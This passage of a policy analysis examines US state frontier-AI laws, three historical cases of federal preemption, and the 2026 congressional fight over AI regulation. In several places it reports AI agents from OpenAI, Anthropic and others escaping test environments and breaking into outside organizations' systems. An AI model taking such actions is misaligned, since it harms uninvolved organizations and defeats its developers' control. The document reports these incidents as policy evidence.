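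Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders requiring it to stop the practices and end the alleged nuisance. SB 53's penalty section lets him seek fines but does not authorize comparable court orders to change how a company tests its models, which may be why he turned to the older laws. If Congress preempts state rules on frontier AI, it should specify whether states can still bring such suits under general consumer and nuisance laws.

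### New York, Illinois and the official reports

New York and Illinois have no enforcement record because their laws take effect on January 1, 2027. From that day, New York's new office must handle disclosure statements from every large frontier developer operating there. California has no registration system, so the New York and Illinois filings should give regulators their first official lists of covered companies.

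New York's office could also respond to the summer's incidents more easily than California can. If it used its rulemaking power to require companies to report when agents escape from tests, Congress could compare the results with those of California's narrower rule. Illinois will have no comparable evidence on audits until 2028, when companies begin publishing audit summaries.

| Date | Event or document |
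|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New York's and Illinois's laws take effect |
| From January 2027, yearly | Cal OES's anonymized summary of incidents; the California attorney general's anonymized summary of whistleblower reports; the California Department of Technology's recommendations on which models and developers to cover |
| May 1, 2027 | California's criteria for approving independent verification organizations |
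| January 1, 2028 | Illinois's framework and yearly audit requirements begin |
| 2028 | New York's first yearly incident summary |
| 2029 | Illinois's first yearly incident summary; California's registry of AI auditors begins |

The first Cal OES report will go to the legislature and the governor. California's law requires it to leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Even a short report could include the number of incidents the office has reviewed.

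If the attorney general's summary contains few whistleblower reports, employees may have had few concerns, or those with concerns may have feared they would not qualify for protection. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people it protects.

The Department of Technology's review will make recommendations about which models and developers the law covers, but not about which incidents developers must report, the main weakness that the Hugging Face hack exposed. Governor Newsom partly addressed this gap on September 18 with an executive order asking state agencies for recommendations on wider incident reporting, mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies and emergency shutdown mechanisms (summarized in Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

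The agencies' recommendations were due on November 16, and Moses was still waiting for the public version when he published his overview that week. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have since proposed a stronger law with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

Any correction to SB 53 could take another year. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make them urgent. If the legislature widened the incident definitions in 2027, companies would probably have to comply from January 2028, about a year and a half after the Hugging Face hack.

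### Thresholds and incident definitions

The summer's known incidents came from companies that Brookings lists as covered. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations. Because these companies were already covered, lower computing or revenue thresholds would not have made any of these incidents reportable.

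This is some evidence that the thresholds cover the right companies, but companies outside the law have less reason to look for incidents and no duty to report them. The Brookings estimate is also uncertain. Brookings wrote that no existing model had reached 10^26 operations, although xAI's Grok 3 had done so in February 2025, and its examples of covered companies do not include xAI. Official registration lists will be a better guide to which companies are covered.

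If Cal OES's first summary shows few reports, the reason could be that there were few incidents, that the law defines them narrowly, or that companies failed to report them. The first explanation is already unlikely, at least if "incident" has its ordinary meaning, because OpenAI alone acknowledged more than 80 losses of control. On Cal OES's reading of the law, narrow definitions explain why the Hugging Face hack went unreported. They may also explain many of the other cases.

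Failure to report is much harder to detect, because the developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. Zero reports could mean that all companies complied fully under narrow definitions, or that several ignored the law.

Congress could make the numbers more informative by requiring auditors to compare a sample of each developer's internal incident records with the reports it filed. An auditor who found 40 losses of control and no reports could determine whether the law exempted all 40 from reporting or the company had misjudged some of them. Bonta's investigation obtained similar information about one company, but only after a well-publicized hack and a subpoena.

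### What administration costs

California has not published what its system costs to run. New York may provide a figure soon, because its large frontier developers must pay a share of the new office's operating costs. If eight companies split a $10 million budget equally, for example, each would pay $1.25 million a year, which is at most 0.25 percent of revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

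A federal office would cost more if it had to judge the documents as well as store them. Ziosi and colleagues write that in its first years California must decide, among other tasks, how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports need attention first. They also say the state must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. If Congress copied SB 53, the federal office would face the same tasks, and a budget that covered only a web portal would be much too small.

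### Whether disclosure changes behavior

Anthropic's response to the Hugging Face hack is the clearest example of disclosure changing what a company did. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,000 of its test logs (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The review found three cases in which someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet and Anthropic's models had entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic stopped the testing, notified the organizations and brought in an outside group to review the incidents.

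That is about one case for every 47,000 logs, so a company could easily miss such cases unless it had a reason to search. OpenAI's disclosure, which SB 53 did not require, gave Anthropic that reason. If OpenAI had only sent a confidential report to Cal OES, Anthropic might not have known to look. This is a good argument for letting a federal office quickly warn other developers about a new kind of failure, with the reporting company's name and trade secrets removed.

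There is less evidence that the required documents change companies' decisions. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex under its own reading of its framework, and the Future of Life Institute's findings suggest that publishing the documents has not stopped companies from weakening their commitments. After the hack, OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments more thoroughly, tightening internet restrictions and adding monitoring. Those changes could reduce risk, but the hack itself gave the company ample reason to make them.

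Eleven months is too short to tell whether SB 53 has prevented a serious incident. The law covers most leading American developers, so there is no good comparison group, and their models became much more capable during the same period. No penalty under SB 53 is on public record, so companies have little basis for estimating what a violation would cost them, and any deterrent effect may not appear until the attorney general wins a case.

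## What happened when earlier state laws met a national crisis

When Congress has faced public alarm over subjects that states already regulated, the results for the states have varied widely. After a deadly meningitis outbreak in 2012, Congress created a national system for tracing prescription drugs and ended California's. Congress passed no general law on data breaches after hackers took the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, and state laws stayed in force. After a child's murder in New Jersey in 1994, Congress pressed every state to adopt a version of New Jersey's law on sex offenders and left them free to go further.

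### California's drug-tracing law

In 2004 California passed a law to stop counterfeit, stolen and mishandled prescription drugs. It required an electronic "pedigree" for each drug, a record of every sale from the manufacturer to the pharmacy. Each package would carry its own number, so a pharmacist could check that a cancer drug had come from the company named on the label.

Companies never had to comply with California's drug tracing requirement. In March 2008 the state's Board of Pharmacy postponed it by two years, the second delay, because most large manufacturers, distributors and retailers said they could not meet the January 2009 deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug tracing plan is delayed*. Later amendments moved the start to 2015.

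Federal law was not an adequate substitute for state laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Security* (2013) describes a 1987 act that required many wholesalers to pass on a drug's sales history but exempted the manufacturers' authorized distributors. Other wholesalers bought most of their drugs from those distributors, so they had to supply a history they might never have received. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule in 1999 and repeatedly delayed it. A court blocked key parts of the rule in 2006, and in 2011 the FDA proposed to withdraw its sales-history requirements. Congress took 26 years to replace the 1987 provision. That delay supports the fear that a flawed federal AI law would be hard to correct, but the 1987 act also left states free to legislate, and about half of them passed their own tracing laws.

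### How much the outbreak explains

In the summer and fall of 2012, the New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy that mixed drugs in bulk, shipped more than 17,000 vials of an injectable steroid from three contaminated lots. House members put the toll at 64 deaths and about 750 illnesses in 20 states (Congressional Record, September 28, 2013). Congress responded with the *Drug Quality and Security Act*, which became law on November 27, 2013, about 14 months after the outbreak became public. Its two titles covered compounding pharmacies and drug tracing.

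The tracing title had little to do with the outbreak. The steroid was contaminated but not counterfeit, and clinics knew who had made it. A record of each vial's movements might have sped up the recall but would not have kept mold out of the factory.

The tracing proposal was also older than the outbreak. An industry alliance published draft legislation in February 2012. Several senators tried to add a tracing system to a larger FDA bill that year, then withdrew it to avoid a delay, according to the trade magazine PharmTech. In 2013, PharmTech reported that California's approaching deadline was "spurring efforts" to pass a national system that would supersede state rules. The alliance included drug makers and wholesalers with competing interests. Preemption was their "number one aim" and held the group together when it nearly broke up, according to Healthcare Packaging's *DQSA would replace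 the patchwork*. The wholesalers' trade association said in Packaging World's *U.S. House passes track-and-trace bill* that it had worked for a federal replacement for nearly a decade.

On June 3, 2013, the House passed by voice vote a tracing bill that did not address compounding. The Senate health committee (HELP) had combined the two subjects in one bill, as its contents page shows. Representative Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican who had helped negotiate the House legislation, complained in September that the House was considering them together only because of the Senate's "intransigent insistence."

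The outbreak therefore explains why tracing passed as part of crisis legislation, and probably some of the speed. California's deadline and industry's wish for one rule had more to do with why a tracing text existed and what it contained than the outbreak did. Both chambers might have passed tracing alone, since the House did so and the Senate committee had unanimously approved its bill. But the proposal had failed in 2012, when there was no crisis legislation to attach it to.

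The title that addressed the outbreak was weaker than some members wanted. It let large compounding companies choose whether to register with the FDA and accept federal inspection. Representative Rosa DeLauro, a Connecticut Democrat, opposed the bill because the company responsible for the deaths "would not have to register." She wanted the House to debate compounding separately, with amendments, but the leadership used a fast procedure that didn't allow them. The bill passed because it was urgent and its text was already agreed, but for the same reasons members did not get to vote on whether the remedy was strong enough.

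### What Congress copied from California, and what it ended

The June bill would have been a poor replacement for California's law. It gave the FDA until 2027 to propose rules for tracing individual packages and never required the agency to finish them. Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, put letters from the state's Board of Pharmacy and dozens of health groups into that day's Congressional Record (2013). The board agreed that a federal system would be ideal but called this one inadequate. It also asked Congress to make the federal licensing standards for wholesalers a minimum that states could exceed, because wholesalers had recently been using pharmacies to buy up scarce drugs for resale, a practice no earlier licensing scheme had anticipated.

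The final act was much better on timing because it required electronic tracing of individual packages within ten years, whether or not the FDA had finished its rules. The board had said it far preferred a fixed date of this kind. *National Rx Track and Trace System Could Soon Be a Reality* (Koustas and Ritsick, 2013) lists the steps as sales records from January 2015, numbers on packages within four years, and a full electronic system by the tenth year. Congress had adopted California's main idea, but not its schedule or its requirement that a drug's whole history travel with the package. After ten years, a company would have to tell its customer only where it had bought the drug.

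When the ten-year deadline arrived in November 2023, the FDA gave companies another year, and in 2024 it exempted small pharmacies until November 2026. California had also postponed its deadlines, so no one can know when its system would have worked.

The preemption clause took effect at once. No state could "establish or continue in effect" tracing requirements that were "inconsistent with, more stringent than, or in addition to" the federal ones. A coalition of cancer groups had asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the national system was running. Congress did not, so states that already enforced tracing rules lost them in November 2013, 13 months before the main federal duties began. The FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 could create a similar gap.

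California's statute would probably have lapsed even without that clause. The legislature had written the pedigree sections to become inoperative once any federal law "addressing pedigree or serialization" took effect. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in October 2013 that members of Congress who liked California's approach had a reason to oppose a weaker federal bill, because passing it would end the stronger state rules. SB 53 is safer in this respect because it gives way only to the extent that federal law preempts it.

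The board got an ambiguous answer on wholesalers. Congress removed the words barring "more stringent" state licensing standards, but still barred any that were "directly related to, or covered by" the federal standards, which could include stricter ones. States kept their powers over compounding. A California Board of Pharmacy newsletter (2014) lists an item headed "E-pedigree Pre-empted" alongside a notice that all sterile compounders must hold licenses by July 1. The authority over compounding was useful to keep because Colorado and Ohio had both acted on concerns about the Massachusetts company before the outbreak, and Representative Morgan Griffith of Virginia faulted the FDA for not alerting other states.

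### Data-breach notification

California's data-breach law, SB 1386, also began with an incident. In April 2002 hackers broke into a state data center that held payroll records for about 265,000 state employees, who did not learn of it for weeks. The legislature passed the bill that summer, and it took effect on July 1, 2003. Any business or state agency that lost control of unencrypted personal data, such as a name together with a Social Security number, had to tell the affected Californians without unreasonable delay.

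Other states paid little attention to California's breach notification law until February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. The company notified about 110,000 people elsewhere only after other states' attorneys general protested. More than 30 states had notification laws by the end of 2006. Alabama was the last to pass one, in March 2018.

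Members of Congress had proposed federal versions since 2003. Congress passed laws for particular kinds of data, including one on health records in 2009, but never a general law. Almost everyone agreed that companies should notify people, so the main dispute was over how a federal law would affect the state laws. Businesses wanted a single federal law to replace dozens of state ones. Consumer groups and state officials feared that a federal law would be weaker than the best state laws and would stop states from covering new kinds of data, such as fingerprints or medical information.

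A 2015 bill would have required companies nationwide to notify people of data breaches and maintain reasonable security, displacing state laws on both. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 29 to 20, largely on party lines, but the full House never voted on it. In July 2015, 47 attorneys general urged Congress not to preempt their laws.

Equifax announced its breach on September 7, 2017, about six weeks after discovering it. Congress held hearings, and members introduced more bills. One draft, from a Republican and a Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, would again have replaced state notification laws. Thirty-two attorneys general objected in March 2018, and the draft did not advance.

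Federal legislation faced other obstacles besides preemption. Committees competed for control of the issue, and banks and retailers disagreed about who should notify customers after a theft of card numbers. The breach was also a weak argument for a federal notification law, because nearly every state already required Equifax to tell its residents. Equifax's worst failures were in security, where a federal rule would have been newer and more contentious. But bill after bill included preemption, which turned the state officials who knew most about breaches against federal legislation.

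In May 2018, eight months after the announcement, Congress did pass something narrower, a banking law that gave everyone the right to freeze their credit files for free so that thieves could not open accounts in their names. States had invented the credit freeze, and California's law was among the earliest. Congress copied the idea, removed the fees that many states had allowed and preempted state rules on the subject. Consumers in most states benefited immediately, which probably made preemption easier to accept than it was for breach notices, where residents of the stricter states stood to lose.

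The long stalemate helped researchers measure the effect of notification laws, because states adopted them in different years. The economists Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared the states and estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent. Nobody could have made that comparison if Congress had imposed one rule in 2003.

### Megan's Law

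In the New Jersey case, the crime came before the state law. On July 29, 1994, a neighbor with two earlier convictions for sex offenses against children murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in Hamilton Township. Her parents said they would have protected her if they had known his record. The state assembly treated a package of bills as an emergency and skipped its committees, and Governor Christine Todd Whitman signed the bills on October 31, three months after the murder.

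New Jersey required sex offenders to register and sorted them by their risk of reoffending. Only the police received notice about offenders in the lowest tier. Schools and community groups also learned about those in the middle tier, and neighbors learned about those in the highest. Washington State had already authorized community notification in 1990.

Congress was already working on registration. The Jacob Wetterling Act, part of the crime bill that President Bill Clinton signed on September 13, 1994, cut 10 percent of a federal crime-fighting grant for states that did not set up registries. It allowed states to release information needed to protect the public. The federal Megan's Law, which Clinton signed on May 17, 1996, changed "may" to "shall," which required states to release that information.

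That one-word change was most of the statute. The House approved it 418 to 0 on May 7, and the Senate followed on May 9. Congress took from New Jersey's law only the principle that officials must warn the public, leaving out its tiers, its procedures and its list of people to be notified. Each state decided how to give the warning. States remained free to register more offenders or publish more about them, and many later put their entire registries online.

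This case is the best historical support for passing a modest federal law and strengthening it later, because Congress did so in 20 months. The 1994 act had left states free to go further, so New Jersey could give Congress an example of a stronger rule in the meantime. No industry was asking Congress to keep the law as it was, and few politicians wanted to defend sex offenders' privacy. A company that had just won a federal ceiling on AI rules would be a much better organized opponent of a second bill.

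The case gives less reason to trust the quality of laws passed in alarm. The economists J.J. Prescott and Jonah Rockoff found in 2011 that registering offenders with the police appeared to reduce crime. Public notification may have deterred people who had never offended, but may also have made registered offenders more likely to reoffend. Congress made notification compulsory long before such evidence existed.

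States can also refuse to meet funding conditions. In 2006 Congress set more detailed registry standards, again with a 10 percent penalty, and many states, including California, New York and Texas, did not fully adopt them.

### Preemption in the three cases

| | Drug tracing | Data breach | Megan's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law | California, 2004; never took effect | California, 2002; every state by 2018 | New Jersey, October 1994 |
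| Shock | Meningitis outbreak, 2012 | Equifax breach, 2017 | Murder of Megan Kanka, July 1994 |
| Federal result | Act of November 2013, about 14 months later | No general law; free credit freezes after eight months | Act of May 1996, about 22 months later |
| What Congress copied | Electronic tracing of each package, on a slower schedule | Nothing on notification | The duty to warn the public, without New Jersey's details |
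| State authority | Ended for tracing, kept for compounding | Kept for notification, ended for credit freezes | Kept, with a federal minimum |

Congress had state texts to work from in every case, but it passed none of these laws within weeks of the shock. Final passage could be very fast once the main parties agreed, as it was in 1996. The months before that were spent mostly on reaching agreement, and borrowing a text shortens that process only if the text covers the disputed points. SB 53 contains no language Congress could use to settle the most disputed point, which is what happens to state laws under a federal one.

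How established the state laws were also seems to have mattered. When Congress displaced California's tracing law, no company had yet complied with it and no official had enforced it. By 2017, 48 states had breach laws, attorneys general had been bringing cases under them for years, and companies had adapted to the differences among them. Frontier AI law is closer to the tracing case for now, with one state law in force and two about to take effect. If that pattern holds, preemption will get harder each year that Congress waits, so companies have a reason to seek it soon and supporters of state law have a reason to delay it.

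Three cases can't establish such a pattern, particularly when they were chosen because they ended differently. They show that Congress can end state authority, keep it or fail to act after a crisis, but not how likely each outcome is. Every result also has other explanations, including the unpopularity of sex offenders and the quarrels between banks and retailers. A fair test would need a list of every crisis in a field that already had state laws, including the forgotten ones that Congress ignored.

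### Where AI differs

The drug distribution network has tens of thousands of companies, and data breach laws apply to almost every business that keeps customer records. SB 53 probably covers fewer than ten large developers, so the cost argument that got the tracing act passed is weaker for AI. A handful of companies could also agree on a federal text faster than the drug alliance did, though Anthropic and OpenAI already disagree about when preemption is acceptable.

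The Megan's Law method is also a bad fit because there are so few frontier AI companies. Congress needed all 50 states to act in 1996 because sex offenders live in every state. Paying the 47 states without frontier laws to copy the other three would add little, because the new laws would cover the same few developers. A federal law that set minimum requirements for developers directly would still let states do more, which was the useful part of the 1996 approach.

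National security gives the federal government a stronger claim over AI than it had in any of these fields. Pharmacy sterility, for example, had no connection to foreign intelligence. National security also gives the president ways to respond without new legislation. After the outbreak, the FDA told Congress that it lacked the authority it needed, a powerful argument for a new statute. After an AI incident, officials could restrict a model under export controls, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, and then tell Congress that no new law was necessary.

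The White House's hostility to state AI rules could matter most, because it could weaken the kind of pressure that produced the tracing bargain. Drug companies accepted a fixed federal deadline partly because California's own deadline was coming in 2015 and only Congress could remove it. Illinois's 2028 audit requirement could put similar pressure on AI developers. But if developers expect the administration to defeat that requirement in court, or to persuade Illinois to postpone it, they will have less reason to accept a strong federal rule in exchange for preemption.

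## How the alarms of 2026 affected the dispute over state law

The alarms of 2026 are a partial test of how a crisis changes the bargaining over state law. Anthropic withheld a new model from the public in April, AI agents from several companies broke into other organizations' systems, and by September AI executives were warning of disaster. Some Republicans who had wanted to stop state laws outright began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for stopping them. But most of the new proposals in the Senate were not based on the state laws, and the parties did not agree on what states could still do.

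The test is only partial because the best-known incident, the Hugging Face hack, injured nobody. Lawmakers might act differently after an attack that killed hundreds of people.

### From Mythos to the House bills

In April, Anthropic restricted access to a model called Mythos instead of releasing it generally. The White House briefly considered making government review of such models mandatory, but in June it settled on a voluntary framework. The same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, a compulsory measure taken without a statute written for the purpose.

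The first House draft appeared on June 4, about two months after the Mythos announcement, and copied much of the state laws. Alarm may have hurried its sponsors, but a 269-page draft that also covered workforce training was probably under way before April. The Illinois legislature had also just passed its bill, which gave supporters of a single national rule a reason to act. The draft is therefore good evidence that Congress finds the state texts useful, but weak evidence that alarm led Congress to use them. Even after the Mythos announcement, the sponsors proposed blocking state laws on AI development for three years.

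The administration's two June decisions probably had opposite effects on the case for a statute. Voluntary review made a statute look less urgent. Senator Josh Hawley, who wants mandatory testing, said in September that the administration was already doing some of it "informally" and that he would like "a little more process around it," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The export controls gave critics an argument for a statute with proper procedures.

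The House sponsors may have drawn the same lesson. The June draft had no power to issue emergency orders, but their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, added one, with hearings and court review. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack at about the time the sponsors introduced the bill, so the Commerce Department's action more likely influenced them. The sponsors had to write the section themselves because no state has such a power.

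### The Senate talks of September

Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating since before the summer recess. Stan reported that Cruz had scheduled a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, but cancelled it before August to concentrate on child safety.

Prospects for a bill then faded within three weeks. On September 10, senators from both parties hoped to introduce one as early as the following week, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. A day later, Gold (2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, though it was still the most likely way for Congress to act that year. By September 16, the window for acting before the midterm elections was "essentially shut," Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is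 closing*. On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

The most visible dispute was about who would test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, also wanted independent testing, but she was not part of the negotiations. Her absence was a serious weakness because the bill would have had to pass through her committee.

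Cantwell's position also connected testing to preemption. She opposed displacing state laws if the federal standard was too weak, which suggests that she might have accepted some preemption if the standard was strong enough. Cruz had moved too, from the 2025 moratorium to a federal duty of care. These positions are the best evidence that alarm brought the sides closer. A year earlier they had argued about whether to have preemption at all, but by September at least some of them were arguing about its terms. This evidence is limited because no senator had committed to a published text.

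Republican leaders did little to help the negotiators. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate." President Trump called the concern a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote, citing the short calendar. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week.

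A senator who might have accepted a difficult compromise therefore had to consider that the House might ignore it or the president might veto it. It is hard to tell whether this risk mattered more than the dispute over testing. Both would have made it easier to delay a decision until after the election.

The talks failed despite industry support. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the executives' warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington. The companies also did not all want the same bill. Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks. That support fits the company's wish for federal preemption.

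### What lawmakers used instead of the state texts

If alarm sends lawmakers looking for a text that is ready to pass, interest in SB 53 should have grown in September. The House's FRONTIER Act, which included state disclosure rules, did get some attention. Representative Lori Trahan promoted it at a Washington event, where she said it should "just be the start," and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited her work as an example of what his party was doing. But some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the bill because of its preemption clause, which was much more controversial than the disclosure rules.

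Senators mostly did not model their bills on the state laws. Thune and Klobuchar started from their own bill on AI innovation and accountability, which a committee had approved in the previous Congress. Senator Mark Warner's bill would have required safety plans similar to the states' safety frameworks, but its reporting deadlines were different. Developers would have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security, compared with 15 days in California.

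After AI agents escaped over the summer, House members Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed requiring powerful models to have a "kill switch" and allowing the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns. The kill switch had been one of the most disputed ideas in California's vetoed SB 1047.

These choices count against the prediction that Congress will copy the state laws after an incident. An incident makes members want to prevent the next one, and a bill about publishing documents can look inadequate for that. But senators were also working on a disclosure bill that month, so the state approach had not disappeared. None of the proposals passed, so the events of September don't show whether a disclosure bill would have done better if leaders had allowed a vote.

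### The blocked bill and the White House accord

On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, saying he had not spoken to a member of either party who thought Congress could do nothing. Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the proposed AI Safety Board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges." He added that federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Cruz publicly made preemption a condition of his support for any bill, even in a week when he said he shared the safety concerns.

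The same day, Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Six AI companies joined it, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). They promised internal controls and board oversight, and agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety.

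The accord's promises went further than SB 53, which does not require audits, but no official can fine a company for breaking them. Roll Call reported that the signatories acknowledged that writing the promises into law might eventually be sensible. That leaves Trump a way to sign a bill later without reversing himself.

The accord probably reduced the pressure for a statute in the short term. When asked about legislation, Johnson pointed to the companies' statement of principles and promised only to "continue to assess and further deliberate." Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing for enormous stock offerings would put safety ahead of profit. Although he supported mandatory rules, he did not treat the summer's hacks as an emergency that required the Senate to act before the election. He told reporters that the Senate should return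 to Washington if a "catastrophic event" happened before then, and should otherwise take up AI in the lame-duck session.

State law could give the accord some legal force. If a large frontier developer wrote the promise to use auditors into its safety framework, SB 53 would require it to keep that promise until it amended the framework. A federal law that displaced SB 53 without imposing an equivalent duty would remove that requirement.

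A Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20 found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. These figures help explain why both parties wanted to be seen acting, but they do not show whether voters want Washington or the states to write the rules.

### The midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3 and will control them from January 2027. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, which many communities oppose because of electricity costs, so it is a poor measure of concern about catastrophic risk.

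Within days, Democrats were planning many bills on AI systems and data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). AI also became an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both men on November 19 asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted support for third-party evaluation and measures against cyber and biological risks, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction. He did not mention the state laws or preemption.

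Van Hollen replied with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Both senators were asking for more than California requires. Hickenlooper's proposed select committee could help the Senate understand the technology, but it would need time to hire staff and hold hearings. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating how to set guardrails quickly. Preventing the worst harms from AI was still a Democratic goal in early December (Associated Press, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*).

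Positions on preemption changed most after the election. On November 19, sixteen days after the vote, both groups of House sponsors endorsed federal rules that states could exceed. Alarm alone explains the timing poorly, because the FRONTIER Act kept its ceiling on state rules through the disclosures of July and August and the warnings of September. It lost the ceiling only once Democrats knew they would control the agenda. Party control does not explain everything either, since one of the sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican.

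The election also made a lame-duck deal less likely. Republicans who want a federal ceiling have a reason to seek one before January, but Democrats can expect better terms if they wait a few weeks.

### The votes a post-incident law would need

The following forecast assumes a serious incident in 2027 that causes many deaths or lasting damage to essential services and is clearly connected to a frontier model.

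Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats "could hold as many as 56 seats" in the Senate. With 56, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate on most bills. They could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but the president could still veto a bill they passed.

| Route | What it takes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | No senator objects | One opponent can stop the bill, as Cruz did in September |
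| Ordinary bill | 60 senators to end debate, a majority in each chamber and no veto | Needs Republican votes and the president's acquiescence |
| Amendment to a must-pass bill | The same votes, on a bill that most members want for other reasons | May have to wait months for the bill |
| Budget reconciliation | A simple majority in each chamber and no veto | Senate rules exclude provisions whose budget effects are merely incidental |
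| Veto override | Two-thirds of those voting in each chamber | At least 11 Republican senators, if Democrats have 56 seats and everyone votes |

A bill could become law without Trump's endorsement. While Congress is in session, a bill that the president neither signs nor vetoes becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays. After a disaster, he might prefer that to a veto or a signing ceremony.

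The annual defense bill is the most obvious must-pass bill to attach AI rules to. Supporters of preemption tried and failed to use it in 2025, and in September 2026 senators sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to it (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Attaching AI rules to the defense bill makes a veto politically harder but does not prevent one. In December 2020 Trump vetoed that year's bill, partly because it did not repeal a legal protection for internet companies, and both chambers overrode him. Congress usually finishes the bill in December, so AI rules prompted by an incident in February could have to wait ten months.

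### A quick transparency law with a ceiling

Congress could enact the states' disclosure and reporting rules as federal law within weeks, since most of the text already exists, and bar states from requiring more. Trump would be most likely to sign a light law with one national standard, but he would still have to give up his position that existing powers are enough.

Democrats would have to concede much more, ending state authority that many of them defended in 2026 and possibly Illinois's audits before the first one took place. Safety groups would get a federal law that they have called inadequate for a year. The companies would give up the least, since the largest already publish most of what the law would require, although Anthropic would have to accept a weaker law than the one it has proposed.

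Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor, so this outcome depends on whether they think a weak law is better than none. They might if the alternative were a veto and the public were angry at Congress. A time limit on the ceiling, or an exception for audits, would make the law easier to accept. The chance of a law of this kind being enacted within a year of the incident is roughly one in ten. It would have been higher under Republican control.

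Hickok and Rotenberg argue that Schumer made a consequential mistake in 2023 by holding much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. Cruz, who disagrees with them on much else, also warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner." On this point, the state texts have an advantage over a preemption clause that leaders might write in a private meeting the week after an attack, because legislators debated the state texts in public.

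### A stronger law with a floor

Democrats could instead pass a law that requires independent evaluation and faster incident reporting, creates a power to stop dangerous models, and lets states go further. Both House proposals from November would move federal law in this direction, and Van Hollen's plan includes independent evaluation.

Companies would have to give up the single national rule that led many of them to support federal legislation. Cruz and like-minded Republicans would have to drop their demand that Congress deal with the patchwork of state laws. Trump would have to accept new mandatory rules, or enough Republicans would have to vote to override his veto.

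Finding four Republican senators looks possible after a disaster. Hawley already supports mandatory testing. Cruz and Thune were willing to discuss a power to block releases, but in a draft that also limited state laws, so they can't be counted as votes for a floor. Finding 11 would probably require the incident to split the party from the president.

A bill with narrow preemption therefore has a better chance of passing than a pure floor. Congress might take over reporting and audits with strong federal rules and leave states free to act on everything else. States would give up the right to require different audits, and companies would still face possible state liability or limits on release. As a rough forecast, a strong federal law with either a floor or narrow preemption has about a one-in-four chance of passing within a year of the incident. Democrats would find a full federal ceiling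 on catastrophic risk the hardest term to accept, while Cruz would find it hardest to leave every state rule in place.

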